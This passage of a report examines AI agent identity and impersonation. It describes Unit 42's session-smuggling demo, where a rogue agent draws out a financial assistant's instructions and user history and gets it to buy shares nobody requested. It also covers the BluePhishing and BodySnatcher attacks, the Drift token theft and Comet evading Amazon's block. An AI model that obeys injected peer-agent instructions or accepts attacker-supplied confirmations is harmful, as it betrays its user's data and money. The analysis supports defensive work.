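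An IETF working group is also developing "transaction tokens" for chains in which a user authorises an agent, which starts another agent, which calls a tool. The OpenID Foundation group reported in March 2026 that these tokens were not yet in wide use. In the meantime, a company that runs every agent in a chain can adopt its own format, but the traveller's agent and the hotel's agent need a format that both companies' software can read.

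### When the authenticated agent is the attacker

Unit 42 demonstrated an attack it calls agent session smuggling, which perfect authentication would not prevent. The researchers built a user's financial assistant and a malicious research assistant that ran elsewhere. The two communicated through the Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents exchange many messages about the same task and remember the earlier ones.

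In one demonstration, the user asked the financial assistant for news about the AI market, and it passed the request to the research assistant. Before returning the news, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions. In its answers, the financial assistant gradually disclosed its standing instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In another demonstration, the research assistant added instructions to its messages, and the financial assistant bought ten shares the user had not asked for. An ordinary chat window would have shown the user only the news summary.

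These demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but Unit 42 gives no success rate and had not seen the attack used outside its own tests.

The attack does not count as impersonation. The financial assistant had meant to contact the research assistant, which, as Unit 42 describes it, presented the extra instructions as further requirements of the task. A signed agent card would have confirmed the research assistant's identity. The attack would have been impersonation if the research assistant had falsely claimed that the user wanted the shares.

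The financial assistant was a confused deputy. It had asked the research assistant to search for news, which gave the research assistant no authority over the user's account. But the financial assistant's model acted on the reply as if the research assistant spoke for the user. The trading system then received an order from the user's real assistant, with the user's real permissions.

If the financial assistant had only had permission to fetch news during that task, the trading system would have rejected the order. This limit would not have stopped the leak, because the conversation was already in the model's input and the assistant had to be able to message the research assistant to do its job. Unit 42 recommends watching for exchanges that drift from the user's request, which might have caught the questions about tools and earlier conversations. For trades and other sensitive actions, it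 recommends asking the user to confirm through a separate channel, such as a phone notification, with wording the model can't influence.

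## Attacks on agent identities inside companies

Before the claims handler can delegate anything to claims-agent-7, the insurer has to give the agent an account. Companies keep accounts in a directory, a central record of who can sign in and what each account may use. Security engineers call an account that belongs to software a non-human identity. Backup tools have had such accounts for decades, and companies are now adding agents to the same directories. An attacker can exploit mistakes made at any point from an account's registration to its removal.

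### How a directory comes to hold agents

Microsoft Entra, the directory for Microsoft's business cloud, has a dedicated system, Entra Agent ID, for agents. According to Compass Security (2026), Microsoft built it on the records that Entra already kept for ordinary applications and added several that only agents have. The most important is the blueprint, a template from which a company can create many agents.

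Datadog Security Labs shows that when an administrator types a name and clicks "Create", Entra produces a blueprint, along with a first agent and a record that represents the blueprint in the company's directory. The blueprint defines the credentials that authenticate every agent created from it. Each agent has its own identifier, so administrators can tell the agents apart in a log, but anyone who steals the blueprint's secret can sign in as whichever agent has the most access.

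In a later post, Datadog Security Labs showed that someone who controls a blueprint can sign in as any of its agents without knowing the existing secret, by adding a new credential to the blueprint. This includes agents in other organisations' directories. A company that uses a supplier's agent therefore relies on the supplier to protect the blueprint.

Somebody also has to be responsible for each agent. Microsoft's documentation distinguishes between an agent's owners, sponsors and managers (Entra Diff, *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes*, 2026). If the responsible employee leaves and nobody takes over, the agent may keep its access long after its work has ended. *Entra Agent IDs* (Bertram, 2026) recommends listing existing agents, then giving each one a sponsor and an expiry date. It also suggests that administrators count the applications in the directory that nobody on the team can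 explain, then check how many can still request a token.

However, an inventory doesn't show whose authority an agent uses. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026), a product announcement, points out that the identity that calls an agent often differs from the one the agent acts as. An employee with few permissions may call an agent that uses the login of the colleague who built it. The employee then gets the colleague's access without stealing anything, much as Tymshare's customer got the compiler's access.

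### Practices that make impersonation easy

NIST's August 2026 post, *Back to the Future*, describes shortcuts companies take that undermine these systems. It draws on public comments and conversations with people in the industry, so it is good evidence that companies take these shortcuts, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

One shortcut is to give an agent a person's password, which NIST calls common among private individuals and employees. The agent can then do anything the person can, and so can anyone who gets the password from the agent. The log will show the person's name no matter who acted. Banks and hospitals often need non-repudiation, which is evidence that prevents someone from denying an action. When an employee shares a password with an agent, the log no longer provides that evidence, because the employee can plausibly blame the agent.

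An agent can also impersonate its user without being given a password. Many developers run agents on their own computers under their own accounts, so the agents can open whatever the developers can. NIST adds that this practice makes it hard to keep a central record of agents, and that it encourages developers to store credentials in local files.

Long-lived keys are popular because they are often the fastest way to get a prototype working. An agent may carry an API key across several networks and tools, any of which could leak it. A leak is more damaging because the key usually gives access to everything the service offers through that interface. NIST also warns that an agent with limited permissions might find credentials that someone else left behind and use them to get more access, a kind of impersonation that requires no outside attacker.

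Companies often rely on human approval to catch such problems, but people who see too many requests stop reading them. NIST compares this to a known attack in which a criminal who already has someone's password sends login prompts to their phone until they approve one. An agent that asks permission for every step can get its users into the habit of approving anything. The Model Context Protocol lets agents ask users for extra information during a task, and an agent could misuse this feature to ask for a password. The protocol's guidance warns against requesting sensitive information this way.

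NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and linking these to the person or system that operates the agent. Within a company, OAuth and SPIFFE (a framework for identifying running programs) can already do most of this. Private customers are harder to protect, because a company has little control over the agents they use and may not be able to tell a customer from an agent that has the customer's password.

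### BluePhishing

Entra Agent ID already gives agents their own identities, so it partly meets NIST's recommendation. In November 2026, the security company Proofpoint demonstrated an attack on it that requires no stolen password. Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (2026) attributes the weakness to Microsoft modelling agent identities on ordinary applications, which attackers already knew how to abuse. Antipov's Russian-language news report *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами* (2026) describes the steps of the attack.

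1. The attacker creates an agent blueprint in a Microsoft cloud account of their own and sends an employee of the target company a link to approve it. The link leads to Microsoft's real consent page, so checking the web address doesn't help.

2. The employee approves the request. An administrator can grant access for the whole organisation, while an ordinary employee can share only their own access.

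3. Entra adds a record of the attacker's blueprint to the company's directory and automatically gives it permission to create agents there. The company can control the original consent, but Proofpoint found that it can't remove this particular permission from the record.

4. The attacker signs in with the blueprint's secret, which the attacker has had from the start, and creates an agent inside the company. This also requires the company's identifier and that of an employee to name as the agent's sponsor. Both are identifiers, not secrets, and the researchers say an outsider can learn them without breaking in.

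5. The new agent gets an access token and any permissions that the blueprint passes on to its agents. In the experiment, it could read information about the company's users and groups.

One approval could let an attacker create up to 250 agents. Proofpoint also found that the user permissions these agents inherited did not appear in Entra's displays, so an administrator who inspected a suspicious agent might conclude that it had very little access.

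Like "Admin Helper", this is an invented agent with valid credentials, so later authentication checks don't expose it. The mistake was the approval in step 2. The employee may have meant to connect one assistant, but the approval also gave a stranger a lasting right to create more.

BluePhishing was a demonstration, and Antipov reports no evidence that attackers have used it. Proofpoint told Microsoft about it before publishing, but Antipov mentions no fix. Antipov says Microsoft planned to let ordinary users create blueprints by default from November 2026, which could give attackers more opportunities. Proofpoint advises companies to restrict who can approve outside blueprints, check the permissions requested, and watch the logs for new agents.

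Criminals have used similar tricks with ordinary applications, with limited success. In an earlier campaign, they sent people to Microsoft's consent page to approve fake applications, including one under Adobe's name. Proofpoint found evidence of account takeovers in only five cases. The applications requested narrow permissions and served mainly to lead people to a page that collected passwords, so most attempts failed unless the victim also entered a password. A malicious blueprint doesn't need that password, so attacks that use one may succeed more often.

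### BodySnatcher

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run their internal support desks and other routine work. Its chatbot can receive messages from outside services such as Slack, so employees can order a laptop or report a fault without logging in to ServiceNow. ServiceNow must verify which service sent each message and which employee wrote it. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that both checks failed for a group of connections that ServiceNow had added for AI agents.

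The outside service proved its identity with a fixed secret, but AppOmni found that ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer. Anyone who learned it from one company's system could use it at another's. ServiceNow then identified the employee by matching the email address in the message to an account, without asking for a password or any other proof. An attacker with the secret could therefore write as any employee whose email address they knew. Requiring a second login factor gave no extra protection, because the attacker never went through the login page.

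At this stage, the attacker could do little except send messages to support staff under a false name, and couldn't see the replies. ServiceNow's agents made the flaw far more dangerous. The company had built a separate entrance, which required a login, for outside agents that use the Agent2Agent protocol. But this entrance only reformatted requests and put them in the chatbot's queue. Costello worked out the format and sent equivalent requests through the chatbot's entrance, which didn't require that login.

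Those requests could start any active agent that the impersonated employee had permission to use, even if the company had never connected that agent to a chat channel. ServiceNow also gave every customer of its agent software an example agent that could create records in any database table. Posing as an administrator, Costello told this agent to create a new user and make that user an administrator. He then reset the new account's password through the ordinary reset process and logged in with full control of the system.

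The agent twice asked for confirmation before it acted. Costello couldn't see the questions, but sent a message telling it to proceed, and the agent accepted the message as confirmation. The developers had intended a human to supervise the agent, but the attacker gave the approval. A request for confirmation protects a company only if it reaches the real user through a channel the attacker doesn't control. Unit 42 recommends using such a channel to confirm stock trades.

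ServiceNow accepted the caller as an approved outside agent because the caller had the shared secret, and believed it was acting for an administrator because it had the administrator's email address. The second mistake was worse, because an email address identifies a person but doesn't prove who is using it. A secret unique to each customer would have made the attack harder, but anyone who stole one could still have chosen which employee to impersonate.

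AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, ServiceNow fixed it a week later, and AppOmni published the details in January 2026. ServiceNow replaced the shared secret and removed the powerful example agent. Customers that ran the software on their own computers had to install an update themselves. AppOmni considers these changes too narrow, because a customer could build an equally powerful agent or an equally weak connection. It recommends requiring a second login factor when a system links an outside user to an account, reviewing agents before use, and switching off idle agents, which can still carry out an attacker's instructions.

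TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* reports that the flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and had no known exploitation. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, a public record of the flaw, also lists exploitation as "none". An attack could still have gone unreported, since the attacker's actions would have appeared in the system under a real employee's name.

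It is unclear how many organisations were vulnerable. AppOmni says that nearly half of its customers in the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies, use the two ServiceNow products involved, but that figure doesn't show how many had the vulnerable connections switched on. AppOmni also calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but it offers no comparison with other flaws, and it sells a product that protects ServiceNow agents.

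### The theft of Drift's tokens

The largest of the three cases was a real attack involving Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales-software company Salesloft. Businesses connected Drift to their other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. Each business authorised Drift's access through OAuth, and Drift kept the resulting tokens.

Attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, from March to June 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), they downloaded code, added a guest user and explored the company's systems. They then entered Drift's cloud environment at Amazon Web Services and took the tokens for Drift customers' connections. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers entered either system, or why it kept the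 tokens there.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported for Google, in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that the attackers used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from Salesforce from 8 to 18 August. The attackers searched the data for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. Customer-support records are a good place to look for these, because people paste them into messages when they ask for help. Larsen and colleagues believe the attackers mainly wanted these credentials, so the theft of one agent's identity may have led to impersonation elsewhere.

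Salesforce received genuine tokens, and nothing in a bearer token shows who is presenting it. Salesloft had failed to protect the tokens, and no Salesforce customer could inspect its protections. The thieves had also taken refresh tokens, which a program can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user to sign in again, so short-lived access tokens alone would have given little protection. Binding the tokens to a private key would have helped only if Drift had kept the key where the attackers couldn't reach it.

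Some signs suggested that the caller wasn't Drift. Many of the network addresses that Larsen and colleagues list belong to Tor, a service that hides where internet traffic comes from, and a commercial chat agent has little reason to use it. A rule that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own addresses would probably have blocked those requests. The attackers also deleted some of their search jobs, but the logs survived, so investigators could check them for unusual activity under Drift's name.

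On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. Salesloft said at the time that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. But on 28 August, Google's investigators found that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then told customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially stolen. Businesses that had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to cancel those keys themselves because Salesloft couldn't.

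Estimates of the number of victims depend on what counts as a victim. The Hacker News (2025) reported in August that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, 22 companies had publicly confirmed that the breach affected them. The count of 22 is certainly too low, because a company may have to tell its customers about a breach but seldom has a reason to tell the press. The figure of 700 probably includes organisations that lost very little. Elastic, a software company, found that the attackers had not reached its Salesforce data but might have read one email inbox, which contained a few messages with potentially valid credentials.

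Salesloft took Drift offline in September, replaced its credentials, improved its logging, strengthened the login for privileged staff and reduced their permissions. In March 2026, it announced that it would phase out Drift.

The attackers did not need to deceive Drift's language model, and the same theft would have worked against any program that held so many customers' tokens. The case still matters for agents because an agent becomes more useful as it gains access to more systems, and a supplier that runs one agent for hundreds of businesses has to store credentials for all of them.

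In September 2026, about a year after the theft, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens, developed with CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. They are meant to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers, as happened in the Drift case. They would have been less useful against BluePhishing, where the attacker gets a new token from Microsoft instead of stealing an existing one.

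### What company surveys can show

Three cases are too few to show how many companies have the same weaknesses. Most figures on this come from surveys, including those Otsuka and colleagues cite on how many organisations give agents their own identities and how many use shared API keys.

Such figures depend heavily on the wording of the question, so readers need the exact wording to interpret them. A company that registers every agent in Entra could truthfully say that its agents have their own identities, even if they all rely on one blueprint's credentials. A company could also truthfully say that it uses shared keys, whether it uses them for every agent or only for a single test agent.

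The sample matters as much. A survey of 400 randomly chosen companies would usually give a result within about five percentage points of the true figure. But sellers of identity software pay for many surveys in this field, and the respondents may come from a marketing list or a panel of people who already work in security. The five-point margin doesn't account for the bias this can introduce, and a larger sample wouldn't remove it. The seller also benefits if the problem looks widespread, and this can affect what it asks and which results it publishes.

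A survey of this kind can still show that a practice exists in a good number of companies, and it can suggest a trend if the seller asks similar people the same question every year. It is weak evidence of the exact share of all companies that follow the practice, and weaker evidence of the number of attacks, because respondents can report only what they noticed. A company that lets agents log in with employees' passwords may honestly answer that nobody has impersonated its agents, because it could not have detected the impersonation from its logs.

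## Impostors among the AI agents that visit websites

A company can keep a list of the agents it has registered, but a public website gets visits from agents that nobody there has approved or heard of. It has to decide almost instantly whether to serve each one, ask for more proof or refuse. Many of these agents are doing ordinary tasks for their users, such as comparing prices or checking a bill. But some visitors are criminals' programs that use a popular agent's name, and some genuine agents pass for people.

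### Names, addresses and behaviour

A website has four main clues to who is visiting: the name the visitor declares, its network address, a digital signature on its request, and its behaviour.

The declared name comes in a user-agent string, a short line of text that software normally sends when requesting a web page. A browser gives its make and version, and OpenAI's software uses the name "ChatGPT-User" when it opens a page for someone using ChatGPT. The string is only an identifier and is by far the easiest clue to copy.

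Website owners also rely on these names when they write robots.txt, a public file that lists which automated visitors may open which pages. Visitors can ignore the file, and an impostor has no reason to obey it.

A user-agent string can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent may use an ordinary browser such as Chromium and identify itself as that browser so that pages display properly. The string then identifies the software accurately but doesn't show who is controlling it.

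A network address is harder to copy. A site sends its reply to the address on the request, so an attacker who uses someone else's address never receives the page. Some operators publish the addresses their agents use, and a site can check a visitor's address against that list. A site can also look up the domain name registered for an address and check that the name leads back to the same address.

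Address checks also have weaknesses. Many operators rent computers from a cloud company, which owns the addresses and may later rent them to someone else. Meunier and Major note that little ties a published address list to the business renting the machines. An operator can buy its own block of addresses, but this is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, so it suits large companies better than small ones. An agent that runs inside a user's browser has the address of the user's home or office, which no operator could put on a list.

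A site can observe a visitor's behaviour, including which pages it opens, how fast it moves and how often its logins fail, without the visitor's cooperation. Attackers can imitate normal behaviour, but this makes their work harder. A criminal who wants to try a million stolen passwords has to slow down to look like a customer or spread the attempts over many addresses. Behaviour is better evidence of a visitor's type than of its identity, because two honest price-comparison agents may act identically.

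### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth is a proposal for agents to sign their web requests. Meunier, who works at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, and Major, who works at Google, wrote the August 2026 draft. Suppose the traveller's agent visits the hotel's public website instead of contacting the hotel's agent. Under the draft, the visit would go as follows.

1. The company that operates the traveller's agent generates a key pair. It keeps the private key and publishes the public key in a file on its own website, usually at a fixed path. The web address of that file becomes the agent's identifier.

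2. Before the agent requests a page, its software assembles the details to sign. These must include the hotel's domain or the full address of the page, the time of signing, an expiry time, a fingerprint of the key, and a label that marks the signature as a Web Bot Auth signature. The software should also add a random value that it uses only once.

3. The software signs these details with the private key and attaches the signature to the request, normally along with the address of the key file. Meunier and Major recommend that a signature expire within 24 hours.

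4. The hotel's website reads the address of the key file. It downloads the file or uses a stored copy, finds the key that matches the fingerprint, and checks the signature and the expiry time. It must confirm that this particular file contains this key. If it looked up the key alone, an attacker could sign with their own key, claim someone else's address, and pass the check.

5. The website reaches one of three results. The signature is valid, or it is invalid, or the site can't tell, perhaps because the key file was unavailable. The hotel then decides what to do with the visitor under its own rules.

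A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds a key published at that address. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. They leave delegation out of the proposal and forbid tying a key to an individual person. The hotel can therefore learn which company's agent is visiting, but it has no evidence that the traveller wants a room.

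Replay also remains possible if the agent signs too little. The minimum signature can cover only the hotel's domain, which makes it a kind of bearer token, valid for every page and action on that site until it expires. Someone who records it while the agent is reading room prices could attach it to a booking request hours later. Agents can prevent much of this by also signing the type of request and the exact page, and sites can refuse any random value they have seen before. The draft doesn't require either measure, and it doesn't require the signature to cover the contents of a form, such as the dates of a stay.

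If a thief steals the private key, the operator can only remove the matching public key from its file. Sites that have stored a copy of the file will accept the thief's signatures until they refresh it, and the draft's example file allows them to keep it for a day.

An unsigned request may come from a person, an honest agent whose operator hasn't adopted the signing system, or an impostor. Meunier and Major warn against treating the missing signature as evidence of any of these. If an operator promised to sign everything its agent sent, an unsigned request using that agent's name would be suspect. As long as operators sign only some of their traffic, an impostor can leave the signature off without raising that suspicion.

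The proposal is still a draft. In July 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force listed it as an individual submission with no formal standing. Meunier and Major intend the August version, which expires in February 2027, to become a standard. People already use it. Programmers have implemented it in several languages, payment networks use signed requests to recognise shopping agents, and some deployments still send an older form of the header that points to the key file. Meunier and Major don't say how many agents sign their requests or how many sites check the signatures, but they do say that most web requests are unsigned.

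### What security companies have counted

Most figures on false agents come from companies that sell services to block them. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports several from Cequence Security, which sells protection against automated attacks.

Over one week in October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer agent. All of them went to the sign-in page and returned errors. The visitors were trying stolen pairs of usernames and passwords in bulk, an attack called credential stuffing. Attackers may use a well-known agent's name because some sites exempt such agents from their usual limits. Attackers can also switch names easily. Cequence Security's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes one who posed as 32 different AI bots while hunting for credentials.

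The 414,210 visits were about one and a half times all the genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week. One attacker can therefore make more visits than the real agents a site is likely to see, and a site that lets visitors in because of the name would then admit more fake visits than genuine ones. The comparison doesn't show that most visits under an agent's name are fake, because it sets one attack on one marketplace against genuine traffic at the sites Cequence can observe.

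Cequence also examined 281,627 agent visits across five industries in mid-October. In 85 per cent of them, the agent was reading pages or comparing products. In about one in seven, or roughly 40,000 visits, the agent booked, bought, signed in or managed an account, and an impostor doing the same could have caused real harm.

In the second case, a genuine agent presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser. In September, a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, and the next day a new stream of automated traffic appeared on the sites of a major telecom carrier. Within three weeks, it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The automated visitors signed in, completed multi-factor authentication, reviewed bills, checked whether phones were eligible for trade-in and put devices in shopping carts.

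A browser update exposed them. The carrier's human customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but its share of the suspicious traffic went from almost nothing to around 98 per cent in about 48 hours. Such a fast switch fits one operator updating a fleet of browsers in the cloud better than thousands of separate households. Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the traffic continued under monitoring.

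The update is good evidence of a single operator, but it doesn't identify that operator, and the link to the newly launched agent rests on the timing. An operator who knew about this clue could easily remove it by spreading the next update over two weeks. The customers had presumably supplied the passwords and codes for the successful logins willingly, but a criminal could have produced the same logins by tricking customers into revealing that information.

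The third case concerns bot scores, which estimate from technical clues how likely a visitor is to be automated. Cequence blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts at one global consumer brand in 31 days by analysing behaviour. About 82 per cent of them, some 2.9 million, had scored too low to trigger ordinary bot detection. Cequence concludes that sites should judge visitors by their behaviour and not rely on scores alone.

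That advice is sensible, but the 82 per cent doesn't measure how much better the method is, because the behavioural analysis itself decided which attempts counted as unauthorised. If it wrongly blocked customers who had forgotten their passwords, those customers would have had low bot scores and been counted as attacks that the older method missed. Pogorelec gives no false alarm rate. She also doesn't say that these attackers used the names of AI agents, so the case is evidence about the limits of bot scores more than about impersonation.

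*The AI Traffic Report* (2026) by DataDome, which sells protection against bots, records 7.9 billion AI agent requests on the company's network in January and February 2026. It lists 16.4 million false requests under the name Meta-ExternalAgent and 7.9 million under ChatGPT-User. PerplexityBot had the highest rate of impersonation, at nearly 2.4 per cent of requests under its name.

The false requests were a small share of the traffic. If the highest rate was 2.4 per cent, at least 97 per cent of the requests under each of these names were genuine by DataDome's count. The two most copied names account for 24.3 million false requests, well under 1 per cent of the agent traffic DataDome handled, whether that count covers February alone or both months. DataDome also uses "AI agent" broadly, to include programs such as Meta-ExternalAgent, a crawler that copies web pages in bulk to train AI models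 and doesn't act for a particular user.

DataDome's low rates are consistent with Cequence's large number of false visits, because an average over hundreds of businesses can be low even when one marketplace is under attack for a week. A site would learn more about its own risk from activity on its sign-in page than from either figure.

DataDome also sent requests under false agent names to about 700,000 of the world's most visited websites. Most returned the page normally, and DataDome calls a false name "effectively a free pass". The test doesn't quite support this, because most public pages are open to anyone and a site that served the page may have ignored the name. To show that the name helped, DataDome would have needed to find sites that refused an unnamed bot and then admitted the same bot under a trusted name.

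Elsewhere in the report, DataDome says that 80 per cent of AI agents don't properly identify themselves and that 80 per cent of sites don't verify agents' identities. It doesn't explain what counts as proper identification, or whether the first figure is a share of the kinds of agent or of their traffic.

Both companies have the same commercial interest as the sellers behind company surveys. Outsiders also can't check their results, because neither company explains how it decided that a given request was fake. Academic researchers could do better by running their own websites, recording every visit and publishing the rule they used to separate real agents from fake ones. Such a study would still miss attacks on sites with valuable accounts, because criminals have little reason to try stolen passwords on a research site with no real customers.

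### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with a built-in assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify the assistant and block it.

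Amazon put up a technical barrier to block Perplexity's Comet on 19 August 2025. PPC Land reports that Amazon alleges in its complaint that Perplexity released a new version of Comet within 24 hours that got around it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

Amazon argued that a company may not go where a site's owner has told it not to, and compared Comet's conduct to trespass with "code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool*, 2025). It wanted agents in its store to identify themselves, and complained that Comet made shopping worse by bypassing features tailored to customers. It also had a helpful precedent in Facebook's 2016 case against Power Ventures, in which the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that a platform could revoke an outside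 company's access even if users had willingly shared their passwords with that company (Jones Day, 2026).

Perplexity answered that it had not accessed Amazon's computers. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), it said the only relevant access "was by users of the Comet browser, not by Perplexity". On appeal, it added that Amazon's reading of the law would let platforms use a criminal statute to block competing tools that their customers had chosen to install. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and the browser maker Mozilla supported Perplexity in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

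The district court sided with Amazon in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' accounts while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court thought Amazon's refusal mattered whether or not the customers had given permission. The Ninth Circuit soon put the order on hold, then cancelled it on 4 August.

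Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site. The user's own computer makes the requests to Amazon. Because of this design, the appeals court concluded that Perplexity probably did not "access" Amazon's computers in the sense the law requires. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

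According to Retail Insight Network, the court limited its ruling to the facts before it and did not set broader rules for AI agents or for other kinds of legal claim. The ruling therefore doesn't give agents a general right to conceal themselves. The outcome might be different for an agent that runs in its operator's cloud, as the telecom carrier's visitors apparently did, because the operator's own computers would then be contacting the site.

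Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court that relies on contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The courts have not yet issued a final judgment on whether Perplexity did anything unlawful.

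Amazon had meanwhile started blocking Muse, a new assistant from Meta. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already declined to remove Amazon from the assistant and said that Muse can use what its users put in secure storage without seeing their passwords. Manic (2026) points out in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that Amazon couldn't exclude Muse through robots.txt because Muse had no declared name to list. Amazon relied on its conditions of use instead, and Muse users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating those conditions. Since Muse declared no name, Amazon must have recognised it from other clues.

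The notice refers to conditions that Amazon's customers have accepted. Amazon may therefore find contract law hard to use against an agent's maker, because it would have to show that the maker had also agreed to the conditions or was legally responsible for customers who broke them.

### Rewarding lies or rewarding concealment

Comet's assistant and the marketplace's attackers responded to opposite incentives. If a site gives declared agents easier access than other visitors, criminals will claim to be agents. If it blocks declared agents, honest operators have a reason to stop declaring.

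Suppose a shop blocks every agent that identifies itself and detects 80 per cent of those that don't. An operator who declares its agent will complete no purchases, while one who hides it will complete one in five. Better detection narrows the gap, but at any rate below 100 per cent, operators still do better by hiding their agents unless getting caught has a worse consequence than a failed visit. That consequence could be a lawsuit, but the Ninth Circuit's ruling made one kind of lawsuit less threatening, at least for agents that work as Comet does.

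Signatures help with false declarations. If the shop gives easier access only to agents with a valid signature from an address it already knows, the credential-stuffing visitors can't get that access by declaring a popular name. They could still publish a key at a new address, and Meunier and Major accept that an agent can abandon one address and set up another at any time. The shop would have to give unknown addresses no special treatment until they had built up a record. That is hard on small, honest newcomers, and it leaves open who decides which addresses belong on the list of known addresses.

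Signatures help only agents that want to be recognised, so they don't stop others from hiding. To give agents a reason to declare themselves, the shop has to treat a declared agent at least as well as the same agent in disguise. It could let declared agents browse and buy on the same terms as people, and limit any visitor that tries hundreds of passwords. Attackers would then gain nothing by using a false name, and honest operators would have no reason to disguise their agents.

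This works for a telecom carrier that is happy to sell phones to anyone's agent, but not for a shop that objects to agents in general. Amazon has complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, and Perplexity has accused Amazon of wanting to keep customers looking at advertisements. If either concern drives the blocking, the shop will want to exclude even an agent that identifies itself perfectly, and better authentication won't persuade the agent's operator to cooperate. The two companies would have to negotiate terms or wait for a court to set them.

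Even a shop that welcomes agents needs stronger checks for risky actions. Cequence recommends reserving extra verification for payments, changes of payee and changes to who controls an account, and applying it to every visitor, whatever identity they claim. But the disguised agent at the telecom carrier completed multi-factor authentication. If an agent can complete the extra check by itself, the check doesn't show that the customer knows about the purchase.

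## Proving that a purchase was authorised

When an agent tries to pay, the seller needs to know whether it is the agent it claims to be, whether a real customer authorised it to shop, and whether that customer authorised this purchase. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), an overview of the card network's scheme for shopping agents, lists almost the same three questions. An attacker can pass one of these checks and fail the others.

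Suppose a customer asks a shopping agent to buy a camera for no more than $50, and a shop receives an order for one.

| What happened | Is it the agent it claims to be? | Did the cardholder authorise the agent? | Did the cardholder authorise this purchase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's agent orders the camera for $50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A criminal's program uses the agent's name and a stolen card number | No | No | No |
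| A thief signs up with the genuine agent service and enters a stolen card number | Yes | No | No |
| A dishonest shop gets the customer's agent to pay $80 | Yes | Yes | No |

Checking the agent's signature would expose the criminal's program but not the thief who uses the genuine service. Requiring evidence that the cardholder had approved the agent would expose the thief too. Detecting the $80 charge would require comparing it with a reliable record of what the customer had agreed to pay.

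### What Visa's and Mastercard's agents sign

Visa's scheme, launched in October 2025, builds on Web Bot Auth, the proposal for agents to sign their web requests. Cloudflare checks the signatures for sellers. Lohe and Allen describe the process in *Securing agentic commerce*.

1. The agent's developer registers it with Visa, which lists the agent's public key in a directory.

2. For each request, the agent's software signs the shop's domain and the page, the times of creation and expiry, a random value that it uses only once, and a tag that states whether the agent is browsing or paying. In the published example, the signature is valid for an hour.

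3. Cloudflare fetches the key from the directory. It checks the signature, the times and the tag, and rejects any random value it has seen recently.

The page and the random value, which are optional in Web Bot Auth, make it hard to reuse a recorded browsing request to pay.

The agent can also send details that identify the customer and the card, such as an email address, a loyalty number or a reference to a card on file. According to Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration*, a third-party guide, the agent signs these details with the same private key as the request. If so, the shop receives nothing signed by the customer. It is relying on the agent's claim to have the customer's permission and on Visa's judgement in registering the agent, although Visa describes the signature as proof of that permission. Someone who stole the agent's key could make the same claims about any customer.

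Lohe and Allen's example is a browsing request, and its signature does not cover a price. A $50 spending limit would have to come from the separate payment details or from the bank that issued the card, which still decides whether to approve the charge. The scheme therefore gives strong evidence of which agent is calling but weaker evidence of what the customer wanted.

Mastercard's Agent Pay works much the same way, with its own directory. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent system records what the customer authorised. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, classify it as evidence for disputes after a sale, not as a way to stop the sale. American Express also plans to build on Web Bot Auth. Lohe and Allen don't report how many agents have registered or how many shops check the signatures.

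### What the customer signs under Google's protocol

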